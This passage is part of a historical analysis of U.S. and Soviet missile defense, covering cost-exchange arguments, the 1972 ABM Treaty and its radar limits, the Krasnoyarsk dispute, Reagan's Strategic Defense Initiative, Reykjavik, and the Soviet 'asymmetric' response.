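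Today's anti-satellite missiles are probably more expensive than those Speed considered. But a modern interceptor at CBO's price would also cost several times as much as a Brilliant Pebble, so the attacker could pay more for each weapon and still spend less than the defender.

### Better technology and the value of a city

Supporters of missile defense have long expected technology to reverse the cost ratio. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) conceded that critics may have been right in the 1960s. But it argued that computers, sensors and launches had since become much cheaper, and that this helped defenses more than missiles because missile technology was already mature. A $3,000 personal computer could do the work of a $5 million machine from the mid-1960s. The paper argued that countermeasures would also be expensive.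 Faster-burning missiles would carry less payload, and the Soviets would need at least ten years to rebuild much of their ICBM force.

The prediction about computers and launches was correct. The argument about delay was also reasonable, since a shield can be useful for years before a rival adapts to it. But Russia, China and North Korea now all have solid-fuel ICBMs, so much of that adaptation has already happened. The number of interceptors needed per missile depends heavily on burn time. The Brilliant Pebbles program estimated that each interceptor would cost about $3.4 million in today's money, excluding launch. At that price, the 14 interceptors needed for each slow-burning SS-18 would have cost about $48 million, possibly less than the ten-warhead missile itself. The 920 needed for each of Garwin's fast-burning missiles would have cost $3.1 billion.

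Guetlein hopes that lasers and other directed-energy weapons will reduce the cost of each interception. A laser can fire repeatedly, so the defender does not use up a weapon with every shot. But its beam has to stay on one missile for several seconds, and a laser in orbit would still be out of range most of the time. The American Physical Society group estimates that an airborne laser would need about 3 megawatts to disable an ICBM. The Army's lasers in the Middle East produce 10 to 50 kilowatts, and a 60-kilowatt naval laser costs about $100 million. The group does not expect lasers to be able to stop ICBMs in their boost phase within 15 years.

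A better argument for missile defense is that the cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of what the defense protects. *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* estimates that a half-megaton weapon could kill half a million people, a loss of about $500 billion if each life is valued at $1 million. At $10 billion to $18 billion to stop one missile, a perfect defense would be worth buying if the chance of an attack during the satellites' five-year life were more than about 2 to 4 percent. A higher value on each life would lower that threshold.

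This calculation assumes that the rival does not respond. If North Korea added ten Hwasong-15s to its salvo for about $200 million, the United States would have to spend another $100 billion to $180 billion to keep the same protection. That is roughly 500 to 900 times what North Korea would spend, a ratio the United States could hardly afford, though it could afford ten to one.

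## The ABM Treaty and the limiting of defenses by agreement

Rivals who expect a costly race between missiles and missile defenses can agree to build no defenses. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost none, although Soviet leaders at first found the idea perverse.

### Moscow's interceptors and the American Nike-X

The Soviet Union began building a missile defense around Moscow in 1963, according to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze. Its interceptors, which Americans called Galosh, carried nuclear warheads. In late 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described six complexes under construction about 45 nautical miles from the city center, each with 16 launchers. American intelligence agencies thought these 96 launchers could defend Moscow against a small attack but not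 a very heavy one, and could not cover every direction from which American submarines might fire.

The Soviets were also building a network the Americans called Tallinn across the country's northwestern approaches. American analysts disagreed about whether it was meant to shoot down bombers or missiles. McNamara planned for the worse case, in which the Soviet Union would have some kind of missile defense around its major cities by the early 1970s.

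The United States had nothing comparable. In 1959 the Army had proposed Nike-Zeus, at a cost of $13 billion to $14 billion, but President Eisenhower insisted on testing it first. McNamara later judged that if the Army had built the system, it would have had to tear out most of it almost before it worked. The successor to Nike-Zeus, Nike-X, had much faster radars and two interceptors: Spartan, to hit warheads in space, and Sprint, to hit those that reached the atmosphere. By 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building Nike-X, and Congress had voted about $168 million for production, money the administration had not requested.

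### McNamara's case against defending cities

In his memorandum, McNamara estimated how many Americans would die in a nuclear war in 1976 with each of two versions of Nike-X in place. Both would cover the whole country with Spartans. The smaller would add Sprints around 25 cities, and the larger around 50. The table gives deaths in millions, both if the Soviet Union built more missiles in response and if it did not.

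| American defense | Soviets strike first, no extra missiles | Soviets strike first, extra missiles | US strikes first, no extra missiles | US strikes first, extra missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| Smaller Nike-X | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Larger Nike-X | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

If the United States struck first and weakened the Soviet retaliation, the larger shield would cut American deaths from 80 million to 5 million. McNamara believed Soviet planners would judge their own forces by this case, so he considered a Soviet response to a shield virtually certain. The Soviets could bring deaths back to 70 million or more by adding 200 mobile ICBMs against the smaller shield or 650 against the larger one.

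McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons cost less than defenses, but by his own figures this depended on how many American deaths the Soviets thought they had to threaten to deter an attack. If 22 million was enough, they could offset every $4 of American spending with $1. At 44 million the two sides would spend equally, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar. If that trend held, the Soviet response in the table would have cost more than the American shield. His argument therefore depended more on Soviet determination to keep a deterrent at almost any cost than on the price of missiles.

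The United States was already doing what he expected the Soviets to do. As a hedge against a nationwide Soviet defense, the administration had sped up work on the Poseidon submarine missile and planned to put three MIRV warheads on each new Minuteman III. It had also spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other ways of getting past interceptors.

### Kosygin's objections in London and Glassboro

McNamara recommended negotiating with the Soviets to limit defenses. The British raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when he visited London in February 1967. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" to reject defenses because offensive weapons were cheaper. He asked what kind of philosophy was concerned with killing people at the lowest cost. In public, he said that defensive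 systems that deter an attack "cannot be considered as the cause of arms races" (Anderson, *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, 1967).

Kosygin told the British that he fully understood how one side's defenses might lead the other to build more offensive weapons. But he said that if every country could perfect its defenses, nuclear war would lose its force. He also predicted that if both sides gave up missile defense, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons.

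That June, President Johnson met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara make the case over lunch. McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Kosygin had already told Johnson that the main source of tension was the buildup of offensive weapons, and he suspected that the Americans wanted to limit only defenses. The American ambassador in Moscow recalled in a letter published by the National Security Archive (1967) that the lunch broke up before McNamara had finished. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara.

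Two days later Johnson twice asked when and where the two sides could begin talks. Kosygin offered to bring a team of experts to the United States, but saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the Soviet resistance to confusion, arguing that the party leadership had probably never heard the relationship between offense and defense explained in detail. That is hard to believe of Kosygin, who, according to the British record, had described the relationship himself four months earlier. He seems to have understood the argument but distrusted the people making it.

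### Sentinel, Safeguard and a bargaining position

McNamara made his case publicly in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he called America's ability to retaliate after a first strike "assured destruction." He said that 400 one-megaton weapons could kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. According to Canada Declassified's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967), he said a heavy American shield would provoke a Soviet buildup, as part of an "action-reaction phenomenon."

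In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a thin missile defense against China. A transcript from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) shows that he named it Sentinel in November. The plan contradicted the rest of his speech less than it seems, because China was much too poor to respond as the Soviet Union could. He had estimated in 1966 that a light system costing about $4 billion could reduce American deaths from 5 million to none in an attack by 25 Chinese missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million in an attack by 75.

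But a system that covers the whole country against China also gives the Soviet Union reason to worry, and McNamara himself warned of the "mad momentum" of new weapons. Others hoped the decision would help diplomacy. Time quoted an expert at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said the United States now had a bargaining chip it had lacked.

President Nixon's administration replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in 1969. The first phase would protect missile silos at two sites, and a later phase would give cities some protection. Safeguard also gave American negotiators something to trade in the arms talks, which the two governments had postponed after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

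### What the treaty prohibited

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gives the text and an official American commentary. In Article I, each country promised not to defend its national territory against long-range missiles or prepare "a base for such a defense." Most of the other articles deal with what might become such a base.

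Article III allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and the other around a field of ICBM silos. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 km. The sites had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, as Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* notes. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but closed the site in 1976.

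McNamara had forecast that American missiles would carry 6,931 warheads by 1976, so even 100 perfect interceptors would stop less than 2 percent of them. If a Soviet first strike had destroyed nine-tenths of those warheads, the interceptors could still stop only about one in seven of the rest, and only if the United States aimed enough of the surviving warheads at Moscow.

Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Any of these could have protected a whole country without a visible network of fixed sites. The ban would have ruled out the interceptors now planned for orbit and the 2020 test in which a Navy ship destroyed an ICBM-class target. The article also prohibited rapid reloading and launchers that could fire several interceptors at once. The treaty also barred interceptors with more than one independently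 guided warhead, which would probably have excluded the Next Generation Interceptor with its several kill vehicles.

Because negotiators could not list technologies that did not yet exist, they agreed to discuss limits on any future system "based on other physical principles." This provision was at the center of a dispute in 1985, when the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow more testing.

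Article VI addressed the problem that Tallinn had raised by barring both countries from giving their anti-aircraft missiles the ability to intercept strategic missiles, or testing them for that purpose. But Article II, which defined an ABM system as one meant to counter "strategic ballistic missiles," set no range or speed at which a missile became strategic. Defenses against shorter-range missiles remained legal, and in the 1990s the two sides were still negotiating where to draw the line.

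The treaty had no end date. The parties had to review it every five years, and either could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States used this provision to withdraw in 2002.

### Why the treaty counted radars

Under Article XII, each country would check the other's compliance by "national technical means," chiefly satellites, rather than by sending inspectors to its missile sites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal what they were looking for. A Standing Consultative Commission, made up of officials from both countries, would discuss anything that looked suspicious.

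A long-range defense needs radars the size of large buildings to guide its interceptors. Satellites can photograph these radars, though they may not be able to count interceptors stored under a roof. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Tallinn's missiles, even if they could intercept warheads, could provide a nationwide defense only with tracking data from such radars, and that many of the launch sites were too badly placed to receive it.

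Radars were also the most expensive part of a defense. They made up more than 70 percent of the Pentagon's investment in both versions of Nike-X that McNamara considered. A country that secretly stockpiled interceptors would still have to spend years building radars in plain sight, giving its rival time to respond.

The treaty therefore limited radars in detail. Those at the capital had to fit within six circles, each no more than 3 km across. A silo site could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. Both countries also needed large radars to warn of an attack, which might secretly double as part of a missile defense. Article VI required any new warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could detect incoming missiles but were poorly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior.

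### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States discovered a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was 479 feet long and 288 feet wide, more than 450 miles from the nearest border, and pointed northeast across Soviet territory, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. American officials suspected it would help direct a nationwide defense. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space.

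The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* found neither explanation convincing. The radar was ideally placed to close the last gap in Soviet early warning but not well placed to track satellites. It broke the treaty on either the American or the newspaper's reading, because Article VI restricted where warning radars could stand and which way they could face. The drafters had chosen features that a satellite could photograph, so the United States could establish a violation without proving what the Soviets intended.

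Soviet officials knew this too. In an internal note from December 1986, now at the National Security Archive, the arms control official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward. In public the Soviets pointed to new American radars in Greenland and England, which were not along the edge of the United States either. Their complaint had some basis, but the Americans were replacing older radars at the same sites, and the treaty restricted only radars deployed "in the future."

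The Soviets halted construction in October 1987, and the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported an offer to scrap the radar the following year. The United States insisted that it be dismantled, and the dispute stalled a review of the treaty in August 1988, according to Asia Times. Two months later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed turning the radar into an international space research center. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, James Baker, that it was an early-warning radar that the Soviets had put there for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), an arms control blog. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the station, which he said was as big as the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar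 Station Violated Pact* reported. Workers began taking it down in 1990.

The radar case was a mixed result for verification. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that construction had been under way for several years when the Americans found the radar. Still, they found it about four years before they expected it to start working, which left plenty of time to respond. Getting rid of it took much longer, and the Consultative Commission could not issue orders. The Soviets gave in when Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces and the radar was an obstacle.

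### Warheads multiplied anyway

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems," according to the National Security Archive. The two countries also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

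Both countries then expanded their arsenals where the agreements allowed it. In 1966, McNamara had forecast that the United States would keep about 1,680 missiles but raise their total to 6,931 warheads by 1976, or about four per missile. The United States put MIRVs on its missiles mainly because of the danger of a nationwide Soviet defense, but it continued after the treaty had banned such a defense. When the two governments exchanged figures for the SALT II arms control treaty in June 1979, the United States listed 1,046 missiles with MIRVs, including all 496 Poseidons McNamara had forecast.

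The Soviet Union listed 752 missiles. With only three warheads each, they would have carried more than 2,200, compared with McNamara's highest forecast of 1,608 for the whole Soviet missile force in 1976. Kosygin was right that giving up defenses would not stop spending on offensive weapons.

MIRVs also made a first strike more effective, because one missile could now threaten several silos. In McNamara's worst case, a Soviet first strike in 1974 with accurate, MIRV-equipped missiles would leave only 90 of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which would then face 7,200 Soviet interceptors. The treaty ruled out those interceptors, but it left the threat to the silos in place and prevented the United States from defending them properly. In the same worst case, the light version of Nike-X would have raised the number of surviving missiles to 280.

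The buildup of the 1970s shows that limiting defenses is not enough to end an arms race, but the treaty may have prevented a larger buildup. McNamara had expected the Soviets to add hundreds of ICBMs in response to an American shield, and the United States would presumably have responded to a Soviet shield with more warheads. Nobody can say how many more there would have been without the treaty, because both countries had other reasons to build MIRVs, including to hit more targets.

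### Later reductions and the people left exposed

The best evidence that the treaty helped comes from the end of the Cold War. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Shevardnadze defended scrapping the Krasnoyarsk radar by saying that the Soviets were "saving the ABM treaty" and opening the way to an agreement on strategic weapons. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which required deep cuts in their long-range nuclear forces. A state can more safely give up warheads if it knows its rival will not build defenses against the ones it keeps. But Gorbachev had other strong reasons to want cuts, including the cost of the arms race, so the treaty was at most one condition for them.

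Critics thought the United States had misjudged the Soviet Union. According to a statement in a U.S. Senate hearing of the early 1970s, American negotiators treated the arms talks as a cooperative effort and assumed that the Soviets shared their idea of stability. In *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Fisher (1989) argued that the Soviet Union had barely slowed its work on missile defense after 1972. Much of that work was legal, because the treaty allowed research and the modernization of the Moscow system. But the Soviets could benefit from the treaty without sharing McNamara's philosophy, because they had good reason to fear Nike-X, which McNamara thought far superior to their own system.

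The harder objection is that the treaty left Americans undefended. McNamara wrote that after a Soviet buildup, Nike-X would not reduce the damage from an attack "in any meaningful sense." Yet he estimated that the larger version would still cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 75 million, a reduction few people would call meaningless. The estimate assumed that an untested system would work well against a heavy attack, and McNamara expected a defense against the Soviet Union to end up costing about $40 billion over ten years, roughly twice the initial price. Even with a system that worked that well, expected deaths would have been no lower if the shield and the Soviet response to it had made such a war a third more likely.

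## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet answer

The ABM Treaty left both superpowers relying on the threat of retaliation. President Reagan conceded that this threat had prevented a nuclear war, but he thought it was a sad way to live. In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* on March 23, 1983, he asked whether it would not be "better to save lives than to avenge them" and called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete."

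### What Reagan proposed

Reagan announced a research program that he expected to take decades. He said it would respect the ABM Treaty, and he did not describe a design. Six days later, in a *Question-and-Answer Session With Reporters on Domestic and Foreign Policy Issues* (1983), he said he did not know what direction the research would take. The defense budget already included about $1 billion for various kinds of research, and he saw no need to double it. In 1984 the program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which most people called Star Wars.

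In the speech, Reagan admitted that defenses combined with offensive weapons could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy," but he also promised to keep and modernize the American deterrent. No president would give up nuclear missiles before a shield existed to replace them. If the research succeeded, though, the United States would have both the missiles and the shield for some years.

Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike, according to Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* The study draws on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Soviet official who had privately conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. American intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses. They thought Moscow would have little confidence in its defenses against a full American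 attack but would value them against "a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack."

Reagan's answer to this fear was to share the shield. He did not offer this in the speech, but he told the reporters that a future president could give the Soviets the same defensive weapon to prove that neither side needed its missiles any longer. When a reporter asked about sharing research data in the meantime, he said he had not thought about it. By mid-1986 the idea had become a draft American proposal, which the State Department has published. Under it, each side would share its system after both had watched tests showing that it worked, and eventually "all responsible nations" would have one.

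Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share the technology, but the Soviets had good reasons for doubt. He could not bind the later presidents who would have to hand it over, and those presidents would know that a rival with a copy of the shield could study it for weaknesses. Sharing would not necessarily make a crisis calmer, either. As with Brennan's plan for two heavily defended superpowers, each side could still gain by striking first if the other's missiles were vulnerable.

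### Lasers a hundred times too weak

Early in the program, planners placed much of their hope in directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with laser or particle beams. A laser beam covers 3,000 km in a hundredth of a second, so a satellite could attack a climbing missile from much farther away than any rocket could. Some designs would have used a nuclear explosion in space to generate a burst of X-rays.

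The difficulty is delivering enough energy. Even a perfect laser beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is about

1.22 λ*R* / *D*

where λ is the wavelength, *R* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror that focuses the beam. For a chemical laser with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers and a 10-meter mirror, the spot is about 2 meters across at 3,000 km. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, gives the example of a 25-megawatt laser that delivers a kilojoule to each square centimeter of a missile. At 3,000 km, that laser would have to hold its beam on the missile for just over a second. A laser with a hundredth of the power would need two minutes, which is longer than the whole burn of the fastest missiles Garwin thought the Soviets could build.

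In 1987 an American Physical Society study group led by Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel concluded that every candidate beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. Chemical lasers, among the most advanced candidates, needed at least 100 times more power. Excimer lasers, which fire pulses of ultraviolet light, needed at least 10,000 times more energy per pulse. The group thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

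### Brilliant Pebbles and a smaller shield

As the prospects for beam weapons faded, the program turned to Brilliant Pebbles, the small orbiting rocket interceptors that Canavan and Teller championed. The Air Force had begun studying an orbital interceptor in 1961, but each Pebble would carry its own sensors in a satellite housing called a "life jacket," so it would not need a separate layer of satellites to find its target. Canavan and Teller proposed spending $1 billion on a trial constellation of 100.

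The available rockets fell well short of what the plans required. According to Lair and colleagues, when Boeing began work in 1987, an interceptor built with existing technology could have added only about 1 km per second to its speed. A 1992 test was meant to try out a 2 km per second version, but it failed. Canavan and Teller had assumed 6 km per second. By the formula for the number of interceptors in orbit, a 2 km per second version would require nine times as many.

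By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the Pentagon had a more modest aim. *Costs of Alternative Approaches to SDI* (Mosher and Hall, 1992) describes the new plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, which was meant to stop a limited number of missiles, such as those fired in an unauthorized launch from the former Soviet Union or an attack by a developing country. In the Missile Defense Act of 1991, Congress explicitly backed deploying a national defense for the first time since SDI began. It wanted to start with one site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, with no more than the 100 interceptors the ABM Treaty allowed.

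The Pentagon planned to open the Grand Forks site in 1997, add more sites and tracking satellites around 2000, and put Brilliant Pebbles in orbit a few years later. The later stages would have required changing the treaty or leaving it. Mosher and Hall estimated the cost at $37 billion for 1993 to 1997 alone, including defenses against shorter-range missiles. The cheapest alternative they examined would have cost $20 billion over the same years, cutting all funding for Brilliant Pebbles and postponing Grand Forks to 2003.

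In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared the Star Wars era over. The Clinton administration closed SDI and concentrated on defenses against shorter-range missiles. By the end of the century, according to the Center for History and New Media, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on the effort without getting a working system. Some supporters think the idea came too early. Schneider, Ziarnick and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Dossier*, suggest that cheaper launches and smaller satellites may now have made orbital interceptors practical.

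### What Moscow feared

Soviet scientists saw the weaknesses of SDI early. A commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov assessed beam weapons for the government and concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Its members could draw on the Soviet Union's own program to shoot down warheads with lasers, which had ended in 1978 after disappointing results. Velikhov also helped organize a group of scientists who worked with American colleagues and published skeptical reports.

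Soviet leaders objected loudly to SDI anyway. In March 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of it, and spoke of overcoming "our obsession." Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space science institute, later said that "if Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

Western analysts offered several explanations for Soviet fears of the initiative. A partial shield might encourage the United States to strike first, and American engineers had surprised the Soviets before. Soviet leaders also felt betrayed because they had accepted the American case against missile defense in 1972, and they feared losing their hard-won equality with the United States. *'Star Wars' Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority* quotes Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that "any simple explanation is inadequate."

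Westwick adds a reason for Soviet opposition to SDI that most histories have missed. The Soviets called its technologies "space-strike weapons" because they thought a laser able to destroy a missile could also attack targets on the ground. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon, which could carry out a disarming first strike almost instantly. A Soviet general pointed out that his colleagues would have no time to decide.

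Some Americans had reached similar conclusions. In 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, analysts at a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could set a city on fire within minutes. The State Department then consulted a National Academy of Sciences committee. Three physicists on the committee, including Garwin, judged that lasers would be poor at starting fires and useless against silos, but might destroy aircraft or blind people over a wide area. The committee considered such weapons feasible but thought a country with nuclear missiles had little reason to want them.

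American officials took this as reassurance. Gorbachev did not, because he judged a weapon by "its capabilities" and not by what its owner said about it. A beam that could burn cities would have needed the same hundredfold improvement as one that could burn missiles, so the offensive threat was as far off as the defense. The Soviet leadership was reacting mainly to what SDI might become.

Soviet political leaders also had reason to fear their own arms industry. Podvig finds that they could not easily resist pressure to match the American program and doubted that they could control the resulting weapons. A limit on SDI would have given them a reason to refuse a matching program.

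### The Soviet Star Wars

The industry got its way at first. On July 15, 1985, the leadership approved two large collections of projects. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, including the system around Moscow and short-range interceptors to protect silos, and SK-1000 covered weapons in space. The goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country decided to build a national shield, but nobody committed to building one.

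Much of this was older work under a new name. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite, even the Mir space station, probably because linking them to SDI made their funding more secure. Its most dramatic project was Skif, an anti-satellite weapon begun in 1976 that still had no suitable laser in 1984. The ministry in charge decided to launch an 80-ton mock-up first.

By the time the mock-up was ready, Gorbachev was seeking a ban on weapons in space, and a successful flight would have embarrassed Soviet diplomats more than it would have worried the Pentagon. In February 1987 officials canceled the experiments that looked most like weapon tests. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment, and on May 15 the new Energiya rocket performed well. The spacecraft then fired its own engines while facing the wrong way and fell into the Pacific. Work on the project stopped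 within months.

The Soviet Union kept the Moscow defenses, but with less enthusiasm. Designers had planned for the system to intercept up to 35 Pershing II missiles, which the United States was deploying in West Germany. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated the Pershings, which removed much of the need for the system.

### The broad reading and ten years in the laboratory

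The ABM Treaty appeared to prohibit testing SDI's weapons, because Article V banned the development and testing of space-based missile defenses. The traditional "narrow" reading applied this ban to every technology. In October 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" reading, which the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had worked out. He argued that the treaty defined a missile defense by the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972, so Article V applied only to those. Under his reading, the two countries had only to hold talks before deploying lasers and other devices based on new physical principles.

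Sofaer had a reasonable point, because if Article V already covered new technologies, the negotiators had no obvious reason to write a separate statement about them. Defenders of the narrow reading answered that the statement concerned fixed systems on land, the only kind the treaty allowed. The broad reading would have let either country test a space-based shield almost to the point of deploying it, which is hard to reconcile with the promise in Article I not to prepare a base for a national defense. The administration said it would keep to the narrow reading for the time being, and Congress later refused to fund tests that went further.

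The dispute mattered a great deal at Reagan and Gorbachev's October 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Iceland. According to the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), each leader proposed at the last session to halve long-range nuclear forces by the end of 1991. Reagan wanted to eliminate all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, while Gorbachev wanted to eliminate all strategic weapons, including bombers, by the same date. Both were willing to stay in the ABM Treaty for the ten years through 1996.

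Gorbachev's text banned tests of defensive weapons in space and confined the work to laboratories. Reagan's text allowed whatever research, development and testing the treaty permitted, which on the broad reading might include tests in space. When Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, Reagan said they had. He added that their negotiators would have to settle what the treaty allowed, because the two sides disagreed. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan presented the American text as his final offer.

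Reagan could not see why anyone would object to a missile defense once the missiles were gone. He wanted it as insurance in case somebody built them again, and he repeated that the Soviets could have it too. He imagined that he and Gorbachev would return to Iceland as old men, each bringing his country's last missile, and give a party for the whole world. He had also promised Americans that he would not give up SDI. Gorbachev replied that the program could continue in the laboratory. He later publicly denied having asked Reagan to abandon SDI, according to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*.

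Gorbachev's demand made strategic sense because a missile shield matters more as arsenals shrink. The Soviet Union would have faced the greatest risk midway through the reductions, when its forces were small but American missiles still existed.

The summit ended without an agreement, and the leaders may have given up a great deal for very little. If Velikhov's commission and the American physicists were right, confining research to the laboratory for ten years would hardly have delayed beam weapons, and ten years of tests in space would not have produced a working shield. The restriction would have delayed rocket interceptors more, since engineers could have tested those in orbit sooner. It is unclear whether either government would actually have scrapped its missiles.

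### The asymmetric answer

Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the arms industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American shield. The military and industry brought their plans to the leadership in July 1987. Soviet officials called this approach "asymmetric" because it meant defeating the shield instead of copying it.

One program, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), was meant to get missiles past the defense. Engineers considered faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings, decoys, maneuvering warheads and spinning the missile. Spinning spreads a laser's heat around the whole body instead of one side, which for a simple cylinder roughly triples the time the laser needs. The most ambitious proposal was to replace the SS-18's second stage with eight separate ones. The defender would then face eight targets while the engines were still burning, and the designers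 expected no great loss of payload.

The other program, Kontseptsiya-R, aimed to destroy the shield's satellites. By Soviet estimates it would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 somewhat overstates the savings, since SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space program. But Kontseptsiya-R's designers needed only proven technology.

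| Project | How it would counter a shield | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SS-18 with eight second stages | Multiplies the targets during the boost phase | Remained a design study |
| Albatros | Warhead glides through the atmosphere to evade interceptors | Two test flights in 1990 |
| IS-MU | Ground-launched weapon destroys satellites in orbit | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
| Naryad-V | SS-19 missiles carry interceptors to low or high orbits | One suborbital test in 1990 |
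| Kontakt | MiG-31 fighter launches a rocket at a satellite | Interceptor never flew |

Few of these projects began as answers to SDI. The Soviet Union started Kontakt two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon. The designers of Albatros wanted an ICBM project of their own and presented it as a way to penetrate the planned American defenses. The Albatros missile evolved into the Topol-M, which Russia began deploying in 1997.

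The Soviets put none of Protivodeystviye's measures into service. The measures were contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s. But the plans gave Gorbachev and his generals enough confidence to reduce their forces without first stopping SDI.

### Did Star Wars help end the Cold War?

Many of Reagan's admirers think SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by confronting it with an arms race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, makes the milder claim in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that SDI played some part in ending the Cold War. The sequence of events lends the advocates some support. Gorbachev made SDI a central issue at two summits and offered enormous cuts to restrain it. Within months of Reykjavik he stopped making limits on SDI a condition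 for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and in December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty.

Podvig finds little support for this account in Soviet documents. The Soviet Union returned to arms talks after November 1984 with much the same positions as in 1983, before its planners had begun to take SDI into account. The most expensive projects in its response to SDI were older than SDI itself, and most of the others never got beyond plans on paper, so the response can hardly have bankrupted the country. Military spending was a heavy burden, but shifting money to civilian needs did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI.

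The Pentagon had also hoped that a shield would discourage the Soviets from investing in large missiles. Instead, they started work on missiles that could get through it. Podvig concludes that SDI made disarmament harder, mainly by strengthening the Soviet officials who profited from confrontation. In his view, the arms talks themselves gave Gorbachev an alternative to the defense industry's plans.

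This is strong evidence against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, though it leaves some questions open. Katayev worked on the defense industry, so his papers are a better guide to weapons programs than to Gorbachev's private fears. Podvig acknowledges that Soviet cost figures are unreliable and relies mostly on what the Soviets built and tested. SDI may still have added to a general sense in Moscow that the country was falling behind.

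Another popular explanation credits Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. Two months later, at a Moscow forum that Gorbachev attended, Sakharov criticized SDI but urged the government to stop tying arms cuts to it. Gorbachev did so for intermediate-range missiles a few weeks later. Westwick doubts that one speech had so much influence, because the Soviets continued to link cuts in long-range weapons to SDI until 1989.

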